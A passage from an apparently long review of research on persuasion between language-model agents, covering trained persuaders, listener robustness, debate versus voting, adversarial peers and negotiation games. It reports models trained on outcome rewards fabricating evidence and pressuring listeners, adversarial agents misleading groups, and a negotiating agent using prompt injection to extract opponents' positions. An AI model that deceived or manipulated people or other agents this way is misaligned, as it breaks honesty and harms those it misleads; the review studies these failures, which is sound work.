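Adding the predictions helped against Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, but not against Llama 3.1 8B. Full training improved the persuader most against Qwen2.5-7B, the listener used in training, and barely at all against Phi-4. A version built on Llama 3.2 3B generalised better, but the Qwen version still moved listeners by 17.5 points overall, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o, and roughly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

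With a list of objections but no classifier, the Qwen persuader moved Qwen2.5-7B by only 11.9 points, less than the version trained with no predictions at all. Replacing the classifier's guesses with the listener's actual ratings raised the result only slightly, from 19.2 to 19.4 points. The useful information therefore seems to be which objections the listener holds.

The trained persuader stressed common ground, answered objections in advance and made concessions more often than the untrained one. It used rhetoric, social pressure and authority less. This change fits the idea that tailoring an argument to the listener works better than general emotional appeals, but the researchers did not test each tactic separately. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar change in a persuader whose rewards were based on probes of the listener's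 beliefs during the conversation. That persuader learned to find out what the listener thought before arguing.

Rewarding only the outcome can also teach a model to make things up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B this way. Against a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The models increased their use of false information, misrepresentation and direct pressure the most, with direct pressure including lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

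After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 for a model trained against a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 for one trained against a stubborn listener. The number of fabricated claims also rose in two settings not used in training, showing houses and nutrition. This is probably because a listener without sources responds to invented evidence much as it does to real evidence, and a persuader can always invent more. If so, labels such as "evidence" or "logical appeal" would become more common as the messages became less truthful.

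### Training listeners

Training a listener to resist bad arguments can make it reject good ones. Suppose two agents are trying to remember who sang a song, and one is unsure while the other is certain. The unsure agent should accept the other's answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Persuasion-balanced training trains a model on examples of both situations, because training on only one can make it accept or reject answers too readily.

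Tan and colleagues extended this approach to conversations with several persuasive messages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. One version learned only to refute misleading messages, while a balanced version also learned to accept corrections. For comparison, they prompted an untrained copy to weigh evidence carefully and accept correct information. The table gives the flip rates after three messages, in per cent.

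| Listener | Exam: corrective | Exam: misleading | Safety: corrective | Safety: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.74 | 96.65 | 71.65 | 94.16 |
| Cautious prompt | 98.60 | 94.77 | 87.34 | 81.05 |
| Trained to resist | 14.35 | 6.57 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Balanced training | 89.44 | 73.54 | 70.33 | 13.98 |

The version trained to resist had almost stopped changing its answers, so it was by far the best at rejecting misleading messages but corrected only about one mistake in 80 on safety questions. Balanced training worked much better on those questions, since the model still accepted most corrections and gave up only 14 per cent of its safe answers.

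On exam questions, the balanced model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers. The difference is probably due to safe answers having a lot in common, so a model can learn to recognise them and keep them. Before any persuasion, its accuracy on safety questions rose from 72 to 89 per cent, but its accuracy on exam questions stayed at about 37 per cent because practice in handling arguments didn't teach it the subjects being tested, such as law and chemistry.

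When trained on a fifth of the balanced examples, the model corrected 86 per cent of its mistakes on safety questions but gave up 25 per cent of its safe answers. Training on all the examples lowered both figures, so more data was not always better. The better choice depends on how often the other agents are right and how much harm each kind of error does. For example, an agent that guards money against unjustified requests might reasonably be harder to persuade than one that takes part in a joint diagnosis.

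Tan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, combining this training with retrieval, which would let a listener look up a claim. That would directly address the problem with the two Dr Smiths.

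## Experiments on groups answering questions with a known answer

In a typical group debate, several agents answer a question separately and give their reasons. Each agent then reads what the others wrote and answers again, and after a few rounds the most common answer wins. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) described this procedure and reported gains on arithmetic and reasoning problems. The discussion is meant to help agents notice their mistakes by reading better solutions. But a vote among separate answers is often more accurate than a single answer even without discussion, so a gain over one agent doesn't show that the discussion helped.

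### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by comparing votes taken before and after discussion. They used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for debates in which every agent read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
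|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Five agents, vote after two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five agents, vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting without discussion did best for both models, and after five rounds of debate the Qwen group did worse than a single agent. The Qwen result depends heavily on simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six sets, voting and debate scored about the same, at 73.2 and 73.4 per cent. The Llama group did worse after two rounds of debate on five of the seven sets.

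To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat each agent's belief as a tally. Suppose the tally stands at $r$ for the right answer and $w$ for the wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer with probability $p = r/(r+w)$. It then reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right, and adds them to its tally:

$$p' = \frac{r + c}{r + w + n}$$

If the answers an agent reads also have a probability $p$ of being right, then $c$ is $np$ on average, and the average of $p'$ is $p$. The agent's belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but discussion doesn't move it towards the truth on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

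For example, if $r$ is 3 and $w$ is 2, each agent is right 60 per cent of the time. If five such agents answer independently and then vote, the vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If they read one another's answers once before voting, the figure falls to 67 per cent, because their mistakes are no longer independent.

The tally counts answers and ignores the reasons given for them, which makes it a useful baseline for persuasion. Suppose three of the five answers are right, but the two wrong ones come with such confident arguments that each counts double. The tally then moves from 3–2 to 6–6, and the agent's belief in the right answer falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If the right answers count double instead, its belief rises to 69 per cent. Whether discussion helps therefore depends on whether right answers tend to have more persuasive arguments.

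Choi and colleagues also tried to steer agents towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from abandoning any correct answer, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 per cent, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tried a more practical method, telling agents to keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below that of a vote with no discussion.

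### When discussion adds something

Later work accepts the martingale result but questions its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under different conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief drifts towards the right answer if agents weight one another's answers by stated confidence and that confidence correlates with correctness. It also recommends more varied starting answers, to make it more likely that one of them is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to criticise what they read, and shows that belief drifts towards the right answer if their criticism favours the truth.

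Each of these proofs assumes that the agents have some signal that points towards the right answer. Using stated confidence as that signal is risky when some agents are adversarial, because those agents can claim to be certain.

Some direct comparisons do favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that listings only implied. Two agents debating for five rounds got 87.9 per cent right, compared with 86.7 per cent for a vote among ten separate answers. Both methods used ten model calls per item, but debate took more computing because the agents had to process more text.

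In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) break discussion's gain over a majority vote into three parts. Through discussion, a group can adopt a right answer that only a minority gave, find one that nobody gave at first, or abandon one that the majority already had. Suppose that in 100 questions the majority is right on 70, only a minority is right on 12, and nobody is right on 18. If the group adopts the minority's right answer on 6 of the 12, finds the right answer on 1 of the 18 and abandons it on 3 of the 70, it gets 4 more questions right than a vote would. When members nearly always agree, there are few right minority answers to adopt, so discussion can do little for the group.

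One experiment compared debate among four agents with a vote among 20 separate answers, using Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. With Qwen, debate averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy and voting 71.6. With OLMo, debate averaged 60.1 per cent and voting 58.2. Most of the Qwen gain came from 60 questions about morality, on which voting scored 30 per cent and debate 50. Without those questions, Qwen averaged 78.3 per cent with debate and 77.5 with voting.

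Discussion in one group turned some correct minorities into majorities and eliminated the rest. The group's four agents were copies of Qwen3-4B with small random changes to their weights, chosen for their different strengths. Before discussion, the majority was right on 217 of 300 questions and at least one agent was right on 252, which left 35 questions on which only a minority was right. After five rounds, the majority was right on 229, and there were no questions on which only a minority was right.

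Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to reasoning or just to repeated answers. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed any mention of the answer, and showed each to an agent. The content of the reasoning clearly mattered, since the odds the agent assigned to the right answer were from about 7 to over 200 times higher after the correct argument than after the incorrect one. The researchers call this sensitivity to truth, but a completely gullible agent would also pass the test, because it would believe whichever argument it was shown. A better test would compare each argument with no argument, to see whether correct arguments move the agent further than incorrect ones.

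None of these comparisons used a leading model of 2026, so newer models may gain more or less from discussion.

### Weaker partners and competitive debaters

A strong model can become less accurate when it debates weaker ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in ten combinations. After two rounds of debate, all ten groups had become less accurate on common-sense questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, seven groups lost accuracy and three gained. On school mathematics problems, six gained and four lost. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but a few were large. On the exam questions, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent, while that of a group with one agent of each kind rose from 58 to 63 per cent.

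A group of one GPT-4o mini agent and two Mistral agents answered 66 per cent of the exam questions correctly by an immediate vote and 59 per cent after debate. GPT-4o mini alone scored 83 per cent. If one agent is known to be much better than the others, asking only that agent can be more accurate than either voting or debate. The debate prompt may also have led agents to change their answers unnecessarily, since it told them to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer.

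The agents' goals matter too. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in other models' work. The models included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1. In the competitive version, each debater defended an assigned position and tried to convince a judge. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling a sound piece of work "fundamentally flawed". For four of the six pairs, the debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone, on a measure that mainly rewards finding every mistake.

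In a second version, the debaters tried to reach agreement. They invented less evidence but often repeated each other's arguments, and a strong agent sometimes gave up a correct judgment to reach consensus. A third version asked each debater to add points the other had missed and to agree with the other's correct points. It was the only version that beat the better single model on average, but it also required debaters to support claims with quotations, which the system checked against the source text. This check may have helped as much as the cooperative goal did, since invented evidence was one of the main problems with competition.

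In a simpler test, *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) gave a judge one neutral, true answer and one persuasive, false answer. The five open models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the answers ranged from 30 to 300 words. The judges often chose the false answer with high confidence, so the researchers penalize errors more when the judge is more confident.

### Voting and consensus rules

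A group also needs a rule for ending its discussion. *Voting or Consensus* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting methods with three levels of required agreement: more than half, more than two thirds, and everyone. Three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas discussed each question.

Consensus rules did better than voting on factual knowledge, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Voting did better on reasoning by an average of 13.2 points, but its lead was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension, and only 0.2 on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. On reading-comprehension questions that the text didn't answer, consensus did better than voting, and unanimity did best.

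Groups seeking consensus usually stopped after one or two rounds, while voting groups had to wait until the third, so some of the difference between the rules may come from the amount of discussion. In a separate test on the multi-step questions, though, extra rounds before a vote slightly reduced accuracy and extra agents slightly raised it.

Under approval voting, where an agent can support as many answers as it likes, 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision, often because agents approved every answer. Making agents more independent improved results. Having each agent draft its own answer before reading the others improved performance by up to 3.3 per cent, and limiting communication between agents improved it by up to 7.4 per cent.

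### One agent reading five peers

In experiments by Ko and colleagues, a representative agent reads responses from five peers before it answers. The adversarial peers all argue for the same wrong option, while the honest peers try to answer correctly. By default, each peer gives a one-sentence reason.

The questions came from exams, a test of choosing software tools, and BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A BBQ question is clear if the text states who did something and ambiguous if it doesn't, in which case the correct answer is "unknown". The next table gives the representative's accuracy, in per cent, on questions about race and ethnicity. The peers in the first two columns were GPT-4o agents, and the adversaries in the o4-mini tests were also GPT-4o.

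| Adversaries among five peers | GPT-4o: ambiguous | GPT-4o: clear | o4-mini: ambiguous | o4-mini: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 88 | 79 | 67 | 88 |
| 4 | 47 | 60 | 55 | 83 |
| 5 | 24 | 52 | 28 | 72 |

Accuracy barely changed with one or two adversaries, then fell sharply once they formed a majority. The reasoning model o4-mini held up better than GPT-4o on clear questions, but with three adversaries it did much worse on ambiguous ones. Most of the other models showed a similar sharp drop, although Qwen2.5 7B declined steadily from the first adversary. Qwen2.5 14B had the most extreme drop on the yes-or-no task of judging whether a request needed an outside tool. It was right 57 per cent of the time with honest peers and 9 per cent with three adversaries.

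Majority voting works well when most agents are honest and their errors are independent. In this design, a simple majority vote among the peers would be wrong whenever three adversaries agreed. GPT-4o's scores of 88 and 79 per cent are far better than that, so it was relying partly on its own knowledge or on the text. On science and mathematics exam questions, it still got 41 per cent right against three adversaries, compared with 54 per cent when all its peers were honest.

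The instructions probably made the representative depend more on its peers. It had to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" without explaining its reasons, and some instructions also required it to integrate every agent's view into one conclusion. An agent told to solve the problem first, and to treat its peers' replies only as evidence, might be harder to mislead.

Stronger models usually made better adversaries. A Qwen2.5 7B representative got 30 per cent of exam questions right against three Qwen2.5 7B adversaries, and 23 per cent against three Qwen2.5 14B adversaries. A Qwen2.5 14B representative got 31 per cent right against 14B adversaries and 37 per cent against 7B adversaries. The researchers call this "perceived expertise", but the messages carried only labels such as "agent 3", so the representative could not know which model wrote them. The experiment therefore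 tests the quality of the writing and argument rather than claims to expertise.

Ko and colleagues also suggest that an adversary has more influence over a model from its own family, but the evidence is mixed. Against the Qwen2.5 7B representative, three Qwen2.5 14B adversaries did more damage than three GPT-4o adversaries on exams, but slightly less on the stereotype questions.

### Longer arguments and information overload

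In the length test, one adversary wrote between one sentence and three paragraphs, while the four honest peers each wrote one sentence. The table gives the results for clear questions about race and ethnicity in groups whose agents all used the same model.

| Requested length | Qwen2.5 7B: words | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 14B: words | Qwen2.5 14B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 41 | 85.8 | 58 | 91.4 |
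| Three sentences | 54 | 86.4 | 79 | 89.1 |
| Five sentences | 71 | 85.3 | 118 | 86.5 |
| One paragraph | 99 | 83.9 | 112 | 86.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 178 | 82.7 | 253 | 81.2 |

Across all the stereotype questions, the 7B model lost 3 to 4 percentage points when the adversary's message grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The 14B model lost about 10 points on clear questions and almost nothing on ambiguous ones. The 14B model's adversary wrote longer messages, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. With 118-word messages, the 14B model had already lost 5 points, more than the 7B model lost with 178-word messages.

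Outside the stereotype questions, the losses were small. Having the adversary write three paragraphs lowered either model's score by 0.3 to 2.7 points on exam and tool questions, although the adversary's exam messages were just as long. On the questions in the table, longer messages also lowered scores less than additional adversaries did. Adding a second adversary who wrote one sentence lowered the 14B model's score by 18 points, compared with 10 for having a single adversary write three paragraphs.

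These results don't establish that information overload works. A 250-word message is easy for a model to read, and the longer messages may have contained more or better reasons. They also took up more of the discussion. If the honest peers each wrote about as much as a one-sentence adversary, the adversary's share of the text on the clear race questions rose from a fifth to just over half. The representative might have followed whichever view took up most of the text, even if it found nothing hard to check.

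Researchers can separate some of these explanations by holding length constant. In the padding experiment in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, which did this for one persuader and one listener, meaningless text produced most of the gain that real reasoning did. But in *When Debate Helps*, Zhao and colleagues used arguments of equal length, and the answer still changed depending on what the reasoning supported. Neither experiment buries one decisive fact among many true but irrelevant ones. To test overload directly, researchers would need to do that and separately vary how many details a message contains, how relevant they are and how easily the listener can check them.

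### Logic, credibility and emotion in a group

Ko and colleagues then gave three adversaries a rhetorical style (appeals to credibility, logic or emotion) and compared the result with three adversaries who had no assigned style. The styles had little extra effect on Qwen2.5 7B, and its accuracy sometimes rose slightly. With Qwen2.5 14B, appeals to credibility and logic reduced accuracy in every group of exam subjects. All three styles reduced its accuracy on ambiguous stereotype questions, by up to 7 points, but none had an effect when the text made the answer clear.

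The larger model therefore resisted rhetoric where it could check the text, but it did not resist length. The reason is unclear, but it may be that the style test used three adversaries, so most of the damage had already happened before the researchers added any style.

The comparison may also understate the effects of logic and credibility. Three of the five standard prompts already told adversaries to sound logical or authoritative, and another allowed them to rely on fake authority. The messages treated as neutral therefore probably contained many of the same appeals, so the test measured the effect of adding more of them, except for emotion, which was largely new.

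In one example, a woman and a man were comforting a friend whose relationship had just ended. The woman talked with the friend and listened, while the man hung back awkwardly. Asked who had failed to respond compassionately, three honest peers chose the man. Two adversaries told to use emotional language chose the woman, and the Qwen2.5 14B representative sided with them. It said they offered "a more nuanced view of compassion", because the woman's talking might have overshadowed the friend. The researchers attribute the error to emotional language, but the representative cited an argument. Since a model's account of its own decision may be wrong, the example doesn't show whether the emotional language or the argument persuaded it.

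A group can also fail because of one trusted member. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* paired a team leader with an adviser that gave misleading advice. The leader's standard instructions included a warning about the adviser, while the representative in Ko and colleagues' study received no such warning. Whether the leader rejected the wrong solution depended strongly on its instructions, the problem, the number and order of agents, and even the agents' names. Results from one arrangement of agents may therefore not apply to another.

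### Persuasive and compliant models

He and colleagues used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from compliant to persuasive. It covers decisions in six areas, including negotiation, marketing and personal relationships. Kimi K2 gave the most persuasive answers, scoring 94.6, followed by Gemini 3.5 at 92.3. GLM 4 gave the most compliant answers, scoring 86.0. These differences are small, but they seem stable because repeated runs gave similar scores. The human participants generally scored lower than the models, so even the "compliant" models were persuasive by comparison.

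The study's Werewolf games also have a known answer, which is each player's hidden role. Models nearer the compliant end identified roles correctly 44 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for those nearer the persuasive end, and the more compliant models also won somewhat more often. Perhaps they made better use of what other players said. But the models also differ in ability, and one that reasons better could both score lower on the questionnaire and identify more roles.

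Accommodating others can also help a player who is hiding their role. He et al. found that wolves won most often, in 45 per cent of games, in two line-ups where compliant models played the wolves, and least often, in 10 per cent, in two where persuasive models did. Each line-up played only 20 games. In a small test with people, a human wolf playing with seven models was on the winning side in 8 of 10 games. A group that trusts agreeable members may therefore be easier to deceive. The obvious next test is to instruct the same model to be more or less compliant, which was not done in these experiments.

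### Measuring how a group reaches its answer

Two groups can give the same answer after very different discussions. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose four measures of the discussion itself. Engagement measures how much agents change their positions, and responsiveness measures whether they move towards what others said. The other two detect domination by one agent and agreement that comes too quickly.

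Influence asymmetry measures domination. The researchers count how often other agents move towards each agent's earlier position, giving more weight to changes that come with good reasons. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all this influence and there are $A$ agents, then

$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}$$

It is 0 when every agent has equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it.

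This measure counts an agent's influence on others but not how often the agent changes its own answer. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had agents debate photographs of diseased crops and counted how often one named another as the reason for changing its diagnosis. Other agents credited GPT-4.1 for 899 changes, Grok-4.20 for 446 and Qwen-VL for 155. Without the weights for good reasons, these counts give an asymmetry of only 0.18. Yet Grok changed its own diagnosis in only 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. A group would also need to compare influence with accuracy to find out whether it was following the right member.

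Premature convergence is harder to define, because agreement may come quickly simply because a question is easy. Pitre and colleagues measure how far apart the agents' positions are in each round. Let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the total reduction in that spread over $T$ rounds, $C_{\max}$ the largest reduction in one round, and $V$ the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

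$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

If the spread falls from 1.6 to 0.4 over four rounds, balance is 0.67 when it falls by 0.4 in each round after the first, and 0 when it drops to 0.4 in the second round and stays there. A steady four-round debate can't score above 0.67, but a longer one can, so balance is a poor way to compare debates of different lengths.

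Pitre and colleagues found that their measures matched human judgments of debates better than consensus or a model's overall score did. On questions with known answers, better process scores were also associated with more correct answers, especially when a group had recovered from a wrong initial majority. But a language model rates the agents' reasons, so a polished argument for a wrong answer could raise a group's process score. Groups also score lower on balance when their agents agree at once because one of them has found a clear proof.

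## Experiments on negotiation between agents

An agent can do badly in a negotiation by conceding too much or by pushing so hard that the talks fail. A tactic that leads to better terms in completed deals may therefore not improve the agent's average result if it also makes more talks fail.

### Feigned desperation and insults

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three bargaining games. In one, Player 1 has $100 and the two players exchange offers on how to split it. If they don't agree, both get nothing. In another, the players swap resources, and in the third they bargain over the price of an object.

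To test tactics, the researchers had GPT-4 play both sides and gave only the second player an extra instruction. A "desperate" player was told to fake desperation and beg, while a "cunning" player was told to be sly and insult its opponent. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by 20 per cent against standard GPT-4. This tactic was both an emotional appeal and a deception, since the player's situation had not worsened.

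The cunning player's results in the $100 game show that a high win rate can be misleading. Excluding ties, it got more money than the other player in 82 per cent of games, while a player with no extra instruction almost never did. Yet both averaged about $49. A game without a deal counts as a tie because both players get nothing, so the win rate excludes every game in which the insults may have cost both players the money. For example, if the cunning player had got $65 from each deal but failed to reach a deal in a quarter of its games, it would have averaged about $49.

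In the price game, the final price also tended to be higher when the seller's opening price was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.72. GPT-4 tended to split the difference between the last two offers, even when that made no sense. When the researchers had a buyer value the object at about ten times its production cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. An argument made alongside an ambitious opening price may therefore be credited with an effect that the price produced.

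### Warmth and dominance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. MIT Sloan puts the total at more than 180,000 negotiations. The first version of the paper, the source of the figures below, covered about 120,000, with 253 participants.

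The agents took part in three negotiations. In one, they bargained only over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant, and a recruiter with a job candidate. These two covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, if the tenant mainly wants to move in early and the landlord mainly wants a long lease, the tenant might accept a longer lease in return for an earlier move-in date.

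GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals. In the researchers' statistical model, agents with the lowest dominance score reach a deal in about 57 per cent of multi-issue negotiations at a warmth of 0 and about 73 per cent at a warmth of 100. The same increase in warmth was associated with 259 more points on average, from a base of about 1,200, but with 61 fewer points among negotiations that ended in a deal. Warm agents did better overall because their talks failed less often, although they accepted slightly worse terms when they reached a deal.

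Dominance had no clear effect overall. Among completed deals, the most dominant agents earned about 41 more points than the least dominant, but the two sides together earned about 11 fewer.

Warmth and dominance together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in points. The instructions also differed in more than warmth and dominance. One entry that scored 0 on both scales read "Be the worst negotiator possible", and a cold, dominant one told the agent to lie about deadlines and make up facts. Some of the apparent benefit of warmth may therefore come from comparing careful instructions with careless or dishonest ones.

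The most successful entries relied on more than tone. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The best all-round agent worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 10 per cent for its own gains, joint gains and opponents' ratings.

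### Who decides how much money changes hands

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, by Sadab and colleagues, compares different models, whereas the MIT competition compared instructions given to a single model. It tests whether the outcome depends more on the requester, which asks for money, or the holder, which has it. The fifteen agents included Grok 4, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, several small open models and two models the researchers had trained to persuade. Each agent played every other in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games. The holder started with $100, and each side had up to ten turns. Requesters could appeal to emotion or logic but could not threaten or deceive.

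When a holder gives away $60, a single game can't show whether the requester was persuasive or the holder was easy to persuade. A full tournament can, because each requester faces both firm and generous holders. The share of the money transferred in a game, $y$, can be written as

$$y = \mu + F + R_i + H_j + M_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average result over all games, and $F$ is the effect of the requester's framing, explained below. $R_i$ is how far requester $i$ usually moves the result from the average, and $H_j$ is the same for holder $j$. $M_{ij}$ is the matchup effect, or how much better or worse requester $i$ does against holder $j$ than both agents' usual results would suggest. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is noise between games.

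The average transfer was about 21 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 obtained 32 per cent as a requester, 11 points above average, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30 per cent as a holder, 9 points above average. Ignoring the effect of framing, DeepSeek-R1 should therefore get about 21 + 11 + 9 = 41 per cent from Claude Opus 4.6. If their games averaged 45 per cent, the extra 4 points would be the effect of the matchup, and a single game that ended at 60 per cent would include another 15 points of noise.

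The researchers then estimated each term's share of the total variation. A few extreme agents could produce most of a difference like this, so the researchers repeated the calculation without those agents. The table gives the shares as percentages.

| Agents included | Holder | Requester |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 46.7 | 2.1 |
| Without the three firmest holders | 41.4 | 3.1 |
| Without the two agents trained to persuade | 29.2 | 2.4 |
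| Without either group | 22.3 | 4.3 |

With all fifteen agents, the matchup accounted for 3 per cent of the variation, framing for 0.1 per cent and noise for 48 per cent. The holders that gave away the least, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, gave away less than 2 per cent of their money, while one of the agents trained to persuade gave away 83.5 per cent. Without these extremes, the holder still mattered more than the requester, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In the last row, the holder's share is about five times the requester's, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 8.9 times.

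### Changing the appeal

In half the games, the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. Some research on charity has found that people give more to a single identified victim, although a large replication did not. The framing affected the requesters' messages, 80 per cent of which named a person when the money was for an individual, compared with 44 per cent when it was for a group. But holders gave about the same, 19.8 per cent for one person and 22.0 per cent for a group. The data rule out a difference of more than about $6.50 in either direction.

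Of the tactics that requesters declared before writing, 35.5 per cent were gratitude and rapport, 17.1 per cent were emotional appeals, and only 0.6 per cent were explicit logical argument. In hidden-role games, however, logical appeals were among the most common tactics. The task probably explains much of the difference, since fundraising doesn't involve checking alibis as hidden-role games do.

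The 0.6 per cent figure also understates how often requesters gave reasons. The researchers sorted each declaration into the first category it matched, checking for gratitude first and for logic near the end. A declared plan to "thank them and explain the costs logically" would therefore count as gratitude. Another 5.2 per cent of declarations were plans to highlight a donation's impact, which can easily be a logical appeal. Some of the gratitude probably followed a donation, because a requester has more reason to thank a holder that has just given it money.

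The requester's share of the variation measures how much requesters differed from one another, so a small share does not prove that persuasion is useless. If every requester's appeals raised donations by $20 compared with a bare request for money, the requesters' share would be zero despite the appeals' large effect. The study can't rule this out because it had no games with a bare request.

Framing and seven features of the messages, such as length, urgency and requests for a specific sum, accounted on their own for about 14 per cent of the variation in results. The seven features added less than 4 percentage points once the researchers had controlled for framing and who was playing. Even that figure may overstate the features' effect, because gifts also led to more requests.

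The rules also left requesters with no evidence to show, nothing to offer in return and no permission to deceive. Every holder was instructed to prioritise keeping the money, so part of the holder's share may reflect how strictly each model follows instructions. Telling holders instead to give what they thought reasonable would help to separate these explanations.

### Refusing the first request

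Most games ended near one extreme. Holders gave nothing in 47 per cent of games and everything in 11 per cent, and they rarely gave more than half without giving everything. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for those whose first gift was $25 to $50.

Agents that more often refused the opening request also lost less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Measuring refusals in half of each agent's games and losses in the other half gave almost the same correlation. The two measures are still partly linked by definition, since money given on the first turn counts towards the total loss. An agent could also lose little without refusing often. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27 per cent of opening requests, but its average gift on the first turn was less than $5 and it lost only 11 per cent overall.

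Recognising persuasion also seemed to help holders resist it. When a holder's private reasoning included terms such as "guilt" or "emotional appeal", its odds of giving money on that turn were about a third lower. But recognition was evidently not enough on its own, since Claude Opus 4.6 used such terms in more than a fifth of its turns and still gave away 30 per cent of its money. Ten of the other agents gave away less.

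### Training holders to give or refuse

Sadab and colleagues then tested whether training could change how readily a holder gives money away. They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader, so the training data contained almost no examples of refusing a request. As a holder, the trained model gave away 83.5 per cent of its money, up from 12.4 per cent before training. Its average gift on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

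A company that trains an assistant to sell or raise funds could therefore make it much easier to exploit. The missing refusals are a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't train a comparison model on similar conversations that included refusals. They also ran the original model through an online service and the trained one in a compressed form on their own computers, which may have contributed to the difference.

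For the opposite test, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 replies by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from games in which those models held the money and gave none away. Separately, they trained the same model as a requester, using messages from games in which two DeepSeek models obtained money. The next table shows the percentage of the money transferred when the original and trained versions played each other.

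| | Original holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Trained requester | 99.0 | 2.1 |

Training the holder almost eliminated its losses, whichever requester it faced. The original holder already gave away nearly everything, which left the trained requester little room to improve, so the table can't show that training holders is generally more effective than training requesters. Against two other small models, training raised the requester's takings from 44 to 68 per cent.

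The trained holder kept all its money in 98 per cent of its games. That is an excellent result in a game where the holder gains nothing by agreeing, but a buyer that refused every offer would never buy anything. Similarly, the listener that learned only to resist misleading messages also rejected most valid corrections.

### Persuasion, deception and threats over a meeting time

In Smith and colleagues' scheduling negotiations, the agent under study scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 otherwise. In the comparison runs, where the researchers told it to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot only 2.7 per cent of the time.

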